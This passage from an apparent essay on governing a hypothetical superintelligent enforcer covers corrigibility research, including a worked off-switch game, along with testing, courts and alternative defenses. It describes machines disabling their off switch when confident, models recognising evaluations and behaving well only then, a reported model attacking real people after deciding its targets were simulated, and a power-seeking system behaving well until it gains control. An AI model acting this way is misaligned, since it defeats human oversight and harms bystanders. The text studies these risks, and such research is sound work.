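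*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three ways in which a narrow mandate for a superintelligent authority could widen. Legislatures might give the authority more tasks because it had done the first ones well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis, succeed, and win approval afterward. Or the boundary of its task might be unclear, since pandemics, trade and migration affect one another. Rost suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that makes delegation difficult, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes. All three pressures would operate at once, and the first would be especially hard to resist because every step would be democratic.

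The European Union has a modest version of such a boundary check. If national parliaments holding a third of the allocated votes object within eight weeks that a proposed law exceeds what the Union should do, the European Commission must review it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to strike. The Commission rejected their objection but withdrew the proposal, which it said lacked support among governments. It could legally have gone ahead with the proposal. Parliaments trying to restrain a global enforcer would need the power to strike down a rule.

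### Expiry dates and renewal votes

The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months and expected them to preserve the constitution. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, won a war in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the limit held because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. Sulla later took the office with no time limit, and Caesar took it for life. Both had armies that would follow them against Rome.

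An expiry date does little to restrain an official who can extend it. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019 to keep an emergency in force at the Mexican border.

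Letting outsiders vote on whether to keep the enforcer could help against all three kinds of failure, because they can dismiss it for harshness, bad values or corruption. Suppose they vote every ten years and a captured enforcer has a 50 percent chance of losing each vote. A capture would then last 15 years on average, because the first vote comes about five years after the capture and removal takes an average of two votes. If an uncaptured enforcer were captured once every thousand years on average, the world would spend about 1.5 percent of its time under a captured enforcer. But if the enforcer counted the ballots or chose the candidates, its chance of losing could fall to zero.

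Voters would also have poor evidence, because a decade without attacks would not show whether there had been any plots to stop. They could learn more by voting on each power separately and letting the least essential ones lapse first. If a ban on some laboratory equipment ended and no harm followed, that would be some evidence the ban had been unnecessary. They would learn more by ending the whole system at once, but an attack could then destroy a city, and plotters would know the date in advance.

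### Courts without soldiers

Courts could free people whom the enforcer had wrongly detained and rule that it had exceeded its mandate, but they would need to see its evidence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, so the court could not check it. The court instead required warnings about the program's limitations and forbade judges to let a score determine a sentence.

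Secrecy also makes refusal rare. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance heard almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. The government revised or withdrew others after judges raised doubts, so counting only rejections understates how strict the court was. But it normally heard only the government's side, and a tribunal reviewing secret warnings of a plot might also hear only one side.

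The larger difficulty is getting the enforcer to obey its judges. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep Black students out of a Little Rock school despite a federal court order, and President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to enforce the order. The court prevailed because a government stronger than the state backed it. When the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to surrender the White House tapes in 1974, nobody had a stronger army than his. He complied because Congress could remove him and few officials would have helped him defy the court. A global enforcer would be in Nixon's position, so judges could bind it only if its own staff took their side. If machines had replaced the staff, the judges' power would depend on whether the machines accepted correction.

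### Machines that let people switch them off

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem of corrigibility in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that, under their definition, a corrigible machine must also not deceive its overseers, and it should preserve its safety measures and tend to repair them if they break.

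Building correction into an enforcer is difficult because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. An enforcer, for example, can't stop plotters while it is off. Soares and colleagues tried to offset what a machine would lose by being shut down, so that it would have no reason to resist. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

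*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which has incomplete information about them. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either permit it or switch the machine off.

Suppose a machine enforcer is deciding whether to close a laboratory. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is making a weapon, which would make closure worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that the laboratory is about to finish a vaccine, which would make closure worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the enforcer waits, a well-informed human will permit closure if the laboratory is making a weapon and switch the enforcer off if it is not. Waiting therefore yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 on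 average, so the enforcer gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

If the human makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 40 percent, it is worth 2, the same as acting. More generally, let p be the machine's confidence that the act is good, with p above one half, and let e be the human's error rate. Waiting yields 10(p − e) and acting yields 10(2p − 1), so waiting is worth more than acting only when e is less than 1 − p.

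| Machine's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the machine defers to people only if it estimates that they make fewer mistakes than it does. A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and any human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A very capable enforcer might estimate that everyone is too error-prone to control its off switch.

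The game expresses Mill's point about fallible rulers mathematically, and it has the same weakness. A machine that doubts its values will accept correction, but one that is confidently wrong, as Marcus Aurelius was about the Christians, will not. Designers can't simply give it more doubt, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with too little confidence becomes ineffective, increasingly so as it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the machine can learn about human wishes only from the switch. An enforcer that watched everyone all day would have many other sources, so it might disable the switch, keep watching and decide for itself.

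A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), models the human more realistically. The machine learns a person's tastes from their choices between options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the person sometimes chooses wrongly between options of similar value. The machine still leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

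*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the game assumes a machine already trying to serve human interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to change any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from performance and ranks safety higher, so that no gain in performance can outweigh it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes machines with no preference between longer and shorter periods of operation. Such machines would not need to doubt their goals. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful and argues that rewarding deference during training could make corrigibility stable, with small errors tending to correct themselves. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), no result yet shows whether he is right.

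The wrong people could also gain control of a working switch. Bostrom notes that during the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible machine, which defers to its legitimate overseers, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. After a coup or a disputed election, a corrigible enforcer would have to decide who was legitimate, and people would depend on its judgment just when they most needed to control it.

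Giving the off switch to more people recreates the veto problem. If any of 200 governments could turn the enforcer off, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of doing so without good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in any given year would be 87 percent. Requiring a majority would nearly eliminate needless shutdowns, but a captured enforcer could then avoid being shut down as long as it kept half the governments on its side.

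### Testing an enforcer before installing it

People could examine a machine's values before giving it power, which they can hardly do with a human ruler. They could run it through thousands of simulated crises and reject it if it abused its position. The test works only if the machine behaves the same way in a real crisis.

The latest AI models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before release. In those tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026),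 adds that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

In the worst case, this could make a test almost worthless. Suppose one candidate enforcer in ten has bad values, good candidates always pass, and the test exposes 90 percent of the bad ones that don't recognize it. If none recognize it, a candidate that passes has a 1.1 percent chance of being bad. If bad candidates recognized the test 96 percent of the time and behaved well whenever they did, it would expose only 3.6 percent of all bad candidates. One that passed would then have a 9.7 percent chance of being bad, compared with 10 percent before the test.

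The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers need to find out how large the effect is. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and, in 43 percent of transcripts, linked awareness of a test to some choice the model made. But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

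A machine's suspicion that its situation is simulated can also lead it to excuse harm. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A machine's good answers to questions about values are therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

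The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main form of control. It recommends releasing systems in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring periodic reauthorization. An enforcer could likewise begin with one region or one type of weapon. That would reveal many unintentional errors, but a machine seeking more power would have strong reason to behave well until it had it. The last stage would also differ from the earlier ones, because testers can imitate a laboratory or a city but not control of the whole world. A machine that gained such control would therefore have excellent evidence that it was no longer being tested.

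### Six requirements for a superintelligent authority

Rost asks whether safeguards like these could work together. He imagines a superintelligent machine with authority over a limited field, such as monitoring threats to human survival. National and local governments keep all other powers, can override the machine or end its role, and must periodically renew that role. He also assumes that the machine is at least trying to fulfill its mandate. He takes six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, and considers the arrangement inadequate if it fails any one of them.

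| Requirement | What it demands | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess and accept the reasons for its decisions | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself to a body that can impose penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power over them | Fails; needs new political theory |
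| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails; design might repair it |
| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Fails; design might repair it |

The two deepest failures, of legitimacy and non-domination, come from the gap in ability between the machine and the people it governs. For the philosopher John Rawls, legitimacy requires reasons that citizens could accept. Rost distinguishes a secret formula such as COMPAS, where disclosure would solve the problem, from reasoning too complex for anyone to follow even with full access. Non-domination is Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. By that standard, a benevolent machine would still dominate people if nobody could effectively resist it.

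For the other two failures, Rost suggests setting limits that an independent body can enforce and using several AI systems with different goals to check one another. The second remedy would make the enforcer much less of a single authority.

Rost's most useful observation is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination stop being independent checks when the authority is superintelligent. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors, judge whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. With a superintelligent authority, citizens must understand its reasons, a committee must evaluate its performance, and critics must know which decisions to contest. Each task requires people who can judge the machine's work for themselves, and without such people all three checks weaken together.

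Rost considers the objection that requirements written for humans were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. He answers that they give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and sentencing software doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that existing institutions can meet some of the requirements, but not that a machine beyond human understanding ever could. His companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), applies the six requirements to six existing ways of governing AI. Legitimacy and non-domination were again under the most consistent strain, while good design did more to improve corrigibility and resilience. Rost made all the ratings himself, and the arrangements for the most capable AI were also among the weakest institutions, so the pattern may have little to do with capability.

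### What a defender can reply

A defender of a limited, revocable authority can point out that Rost's hardest problems concern superintelligence. Human officials with ordinary software could explain their decisions to a court, and a committee could understand those decisions. This reply is sound, but human officials would lack the speed and reach that make a machine attractive. Tens of millions of officers would also bring back the ordinary risks of error and faction, though people already know something about controlling those risks.

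If the enforcer is a machine, the defender can argue that people often trust authorities they don't understand, as patients do when they judge surgeons by their survival rates. Rost takes this argument seriously, and it would work for an enforcer that put out fires or forecast storms. It works badly for one that detains people before they act, because nobody sees what those people would have done. A machine clever enough to anticipate how people measured its record could also influence the measurements.

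A better reply is that stopping a machine takes much less understanding than supervising it. A factory worker can press an emergency button without knowing how the robot works. If people could reliably switch the enforcer off whenever they lost confidence in it, they would not need to follow its reasoning. Rost allows for this, since he treats corrigibility as an unsolved technical problem rather than an impossible one. But he requires that people be able to use the override with the abilities they have, and they would still need to notice that something was wrong.

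The defender also has to explain how an authority that someone can stop is still a sole enforcer. If a council of governments can stop the enforcer, the council is the stronger power, and a faction would try to capture it. The designers could make the council less worth capturing by letting it stop the enforcer but never command it. Whoever captured the council could then leave the world unprotected, but could not use the enforcer against their opponents.

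That is probably the most defensible form of single authority, and its main drawback is the time it spends switched off. Even a day might be too long if someone could use a weapon within hours, so the council would hesitate to switch the authority off even when it had good reason to.

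## Protection without a single enforcer, and how the risks compare

A council would hesitate less to switch off a faulty enforcer if the world had other defenses while it was off. Good enough defenses might make the enforcer unnecessary. The main options are controls on particular materials and laboratories, technology that reduces the harm from an attack, treaties that several states enforce, and authorities whose powers overlap.

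### Controls on materials and laboratories

An article in Lawfare points out that making a pathogen and starting an epidemic with it still takes DNA, laboratory equipment and a way to spread it, although the barriers keep falling. Bostrom lists possible safeguards. Governments could run background checks on people in certain laboratories, monitor their work and license amateur biologists. Instead of buying machines that synthesize DNA, researchers could order it from a few closely watched companies, which would check every customer.

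Such controls cover fewer people, so they wrongly flag fewer. If a million people worldwide used this equipment, an alarm that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the people it covered would flag about 1,000, compared with about 8 million if it covered everyone in the world.

Several weak controls can together provide strong protection. Suppose an attacker has to get past four controls, and each stops 70 percent of attempts. If the controls fail independently, 0.8 percent of attempts succeed (0.3⁴). But if one attacker in twenty can defeat all four, for example with help from a state laboratory, the figure rises to 5.8 percent.

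Controls work best while a weapon is new. Bostrom thinks several years might pass before an average person could use a dangerous discovery in biology, and screening the specialists who could use it sooner would give others time to prepare. Controls fail when the ingredients are already widely available, like the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" thought experiment.

Somebody also has to know which technologies to control. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show the dangerous ones in advance. He compares making it to the work of a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part of a car but knows which groups of parts tend to fail. Governments could then steer research away from the dangerous technologies without watching everybody.

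A thought experiment in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a reason for doubt. It imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and nobody would suspect any danger until chemists understood that a strong spark and a little oxygen could set the whole landscape alight. In discovering the danger, they would also learn how to cause it.

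### Vaccines, masks and clean air

Protective technology works without anyone identifying the attacker, so using it doesn't require accusing anyone. It also doesn't have to be perfect. If each person with a virus would otherwise infect three others, air filters that prevented 40 percent of infections and masks that prevented half of the rest would reduce the number to 0.9 (3 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the outbreak would die out.

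Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later, in December. A worse virus might spread too fast for that. Starting from 100 cases and doubling every three days, it would infect everyone in the world in about 79 days, ignoring the slowdown as fewer people remain to infect. Masks and filters that stretched the doubling time to six days would give vaccine makers 158 days, so they would still have to work about twice as fast as they did in 2020.

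Some attacks would succeed against any defense. A virus that caused no symptoms for months could infect most people before anyone noticed it, and nuclear explosions have no equivalent of a vaccine. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. But he thinks destruction may keep its advantage over some defenses however far technology advances.

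### Resilience or nonproliferation

The recent debate over AI is about the same choice between blocking access to a danger and preparing for its use. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several leading developers have restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Governments could go further and try to stop powerful models from spreading at all by licensing developers, limiting chip exports, and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

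In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this nonproliferation and reject it in favor of resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that nonproliferation is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Once someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one, the barrier fails, and a society that relied on it has no other defenses ready.

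Nuclear nonproliferation also has a chokepoint, and it is a solid one because enriched uranium is hard to make. Guarding it has still taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI depends on no comparable material. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions to maintain even that gap. As an American precedent for such overreach, they cite the first draft of a Senate bill written after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a criminal.

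For biology, their version of resilience includes better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to get around both. For computer security, it includes rewards for people who report security flaws, and AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes mostly from computer security. Programs that far outpace people at finding certain software flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the first internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that AI might do so again. The precedent is weakest for the threats that worry Bostrom most, such as pathogens, because deaths can't be reversed the way a company's network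 can be rebuilt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some forms of resilience conflict with other kinds of safety. Making powerful AI widely available would help defenders, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Resilience is also much more complicated than giving an order to a few AI companies, because it requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and work together, which they say the US government does badly.

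A sole enforcer would be the same kind of chokepoint. It could stockpile masks and vaccines as well as hunt plotters, but the better the enforcer seemed to work, the harder it would be to persuade anyone to pay for the stockpiles.

### Treaties and overlapping inspectors

States can share enforcement without creating a ruler above themselves. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and Bostrom gives treaties and other efforts against proliferation part of the credit. These efforts did not stop North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

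Biological weapons are harder to police because a small laboratory can make them. *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity* points out that the treaty banning them has no real means of verification and no body to enforce it. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge bioweapons program for about two decades.

Inspectors from several authorities can cover the same territory. Under a 1991 agreement, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects both countries' sites. Such overlap could help with the badly policed state that causes most of the risk in a divided world. If a second inspectorate caught 90 percent of the plots that the local police missed, the chance of a plot going undetected there would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar arrangement for AI, with several regulators,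 ideally in competition.

The authorities could let any one of them order an inspection, since an unnecessary inspection does little harm, but require a majority to approve a detention. If the authorities used different thresholds, the public could compare their results and see whether the stricter authorities were detaining people needlessly. This depends on governments admitting foreign inspectors, and a state powerful enough to ignore sanctions could refuse.

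### Speeding up progress or redirecting it

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok proposes faster progress in every field. He argues that dangerous inventions almost always have antidotes, such as vaccines for engineered viruses, so the danger lies in the time between the two. If an antidote arrives ten years after a weapon and the risk in between is 2 percent a year, the total risk is 18 percent. Doubling the pace of research shortens the wait to five years and cuts the total risk to 10 percent.

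Tabarrok also doubts that a global state would use its power to reduce risk. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming even though they have the power to stop. A state determined to keep control would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself and would have reason to suppress any invention that threatened its position.

Critics replied that an antidote must be delivered as well as discovered, and that while one person can release a pathogen, a vaccine has to reach billions. If delivery takes another five years regardless of how fast research goes, doubling the pace of research cuts the risk in the example only from 26 to 18 percent. They also objected that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's position by suggesting that even a slight belief in the vulnerable world hypothesis would require watching everyone. This objection is fair, since Bostrom makes no overall recommendation,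 but it doesn't answer Tabarrok's doubts about governments. Bostrom says little about how to make a powerful authority use its power well.

Nielsen would rather change the direction of progress than its speed. Markets supply too little safety because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. One remedy he considers is a tax on technologies that harm others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". Such a tax would make protective inventions relatively more profitable.

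He also asks whether surveillance could make people freer. He uses the term "provably beneficial surveillance" for a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now, though he has no design for one. He notes that existing surveillance agencies have little outside oversight or competition and rarely delegate work to people with different motives, and he finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious room for improvement. But he thinks surveillance lends itself to monopoly, which would rule out adding competition. He is also uneasy about technical solutions in general, because they transfer power to the people who design them.

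### Fragility without an enemy

Vaccines, masks and inspections all depend on factories, networks and supply chains that could themselves fail. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that as such systems come to rely on one another, a general collapse becomes more likely even if nobody attacks. If a system needs every one of its parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is

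1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

With 100 parts that each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the result is 9.5 percent.

Even when there are many companies, they can fail together. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their different suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. A company that fails bears only its own losses, so it spends less on backups than would be best for society. Manheim adds that moderate spending on backups can be dangerous, because systems that rarely fail have time to grow more complex before a large failure comes. He presents inevitable collapse as a hypothesis that would be wrong if new technologies came to favor robustness over efficiency.

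Preventive policing does nothing about this danger, because there is no plotter to stop. Manheim thinks effective global governance could help, and a sole enforcer could order companies to keep spare stocks. But it would also be one more system that everything else depended on. Manheim notes that in ecosystems several different species can do the same job, while engineers usually install an identical backup, which tends to fail for the same reasons as the original. By this reasoning, several different authorities are safer than several branches of one.

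### Whether the world can wait

If other defenses can handle today's threats, governments could put off building an enforcer until a worse threat appeared. Bostrom doubts they would have time. Before states can act together, someone has to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom writes that getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but the Cold War superpowers still did not do it.

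To show how short the warning might be, Bostrom imagines that a laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. Governments might even have to act before the danger was clear to everyone, because some people would deny it or because nobody could explain it without revealing the method.

That is why Bostrom considers a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby. He calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. But if a careful early project prevented a panicked one later, it might reduce the overall risk of tyranny. Bostrom adds that even if the system increased that risk, the protection might be worth it.

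Governments do act hastily after attacks. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after September 11, 2001. Whether an early project would help depends on how likely panic is. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that people will one day build an enforcer in a panic, and half of such enforcers become tyrannies. The risk of tyranny is then 10 percent. An early project that always prevented the panic would reduce that risk only if its own risk of tyranny was below 10 percent. If it prevented the panic only half the time, its own risk would have to be below about 5 percent.

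Bostrom's point about timing applies equally to vaccine factories, stocks of masks and inspection agreements, which also have to exist before an attack. Nobody could use these to rule the world, so preparing them early is much easier to justify than creating an enforcer early.

### A break-even comparison

A simple formula shows what the choice depends on, although the numbers below are only illustrative. Let x be the yearly risk of a catastrophe without an enforcer, and y the yearly risk that remains with one. Let h be the yearly chance that someone irreversibly captures the enforcer, and d how bad such a capture is relative to a catastrophe. An enforcer is preferable when

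x > y + d × h

Suppose x is 0.5 percent, y is 0.1 percent, h is 0.3 percent and d is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.4 percent, so the enforcer is the slightly better option, but modest changes to these values would reverse the result.

| Case | Without an enforcer (x) | With an enforcer (y + d × h) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5% | 0.4% | Enforcer |
| Resilience cuts x to 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | No enforcer |
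| Capture is 1.5 times as bad as catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.55% | No enforcer |
| Easier weapons raise x to 1% | 1% | 0.4% | Enforcer |

Resilience would also protect a world with an enforcer. If it reduced y in the same proportion as x, to 0.06 percent, the right-hand side would be 0.36 percent, still more than 0.3 percent. Better vaccines would not prevent capture. The formula leaves out the enforcer's everyday effects, including the harm to innocent detainees and benefits such as less crime and fewer wars.

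Of the four inputs, x has the most evidence, though much of that evidence is disputed. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. An even chance over 40 years corresponds to a risk of 1.7 percent a year. He adds that other scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low.

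For pandemics, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly risks from forecasts by specialists and by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The specialists expect the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to be 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than before 2030, which would nearly double it to very roughly 0.4 percent. But many pandemics and nuclear wars would kill far fewer than 15 percent of humanity, so x could be well below these figures.

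Researchers can also partly test how much resilience would reduce x by measuring how well filters clean the air or how many dangerous DNA orders get past screening.

Nobody has observed y, because no enforcer has existed. Accidents like Castle Bravo and the breakdowns Manheim describes would still happen. Ćirković adds that a harsh enforcer might create new plotters. His example is Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. This effect would probably be small, since by Bostrom's reasoning even doubling the apocalyptic residual should only slightly raise the risk from easy mass destruction.

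The evidence for h is indirect. Many factions have captured national governments, but h includes only permanent captures, so it depends on a recovery rate that nobody has measured for a world government.

The value of d is mostly a moral judgment. Caplan thinks endless totalitarianism may be worse than extinction, which would put d above 1. Someone who thinks life under a tyranny would still be worth living might put d below 1. But if x mostly covers disasters from which civilization would recover, even that person could consider a permanent tyranny several times worse. With the other starting figures unchanged, the enforcer is the worse option once d exceeds 1.33.

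Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI. They argue that nobody has similar past events or a precise model to derive the probabilities from, and that estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If x could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent, people can't use the formula to decide whether to build an enforcer, though they can still use it to see which of their disagreements would change the answer.

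The risks may also change over time. Both groups of forecasters expect the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to fall after 2050. Suppose x is 0.5 percent for 25 years and 0.2 percent afterward, while the enforcer's combined risk stays at 0.4 percent. Over a century, the chance of a catastrophe or an irreversible capture is 24 percent without an enforcer, 33 percent with a permanent one, and 22 percent with one that people dismiss after 25 years. But never building the enforcer would be safer if there were more than about an 18 percent chance that people would fail to dismiss it on time and it would stay for the rest of the century.
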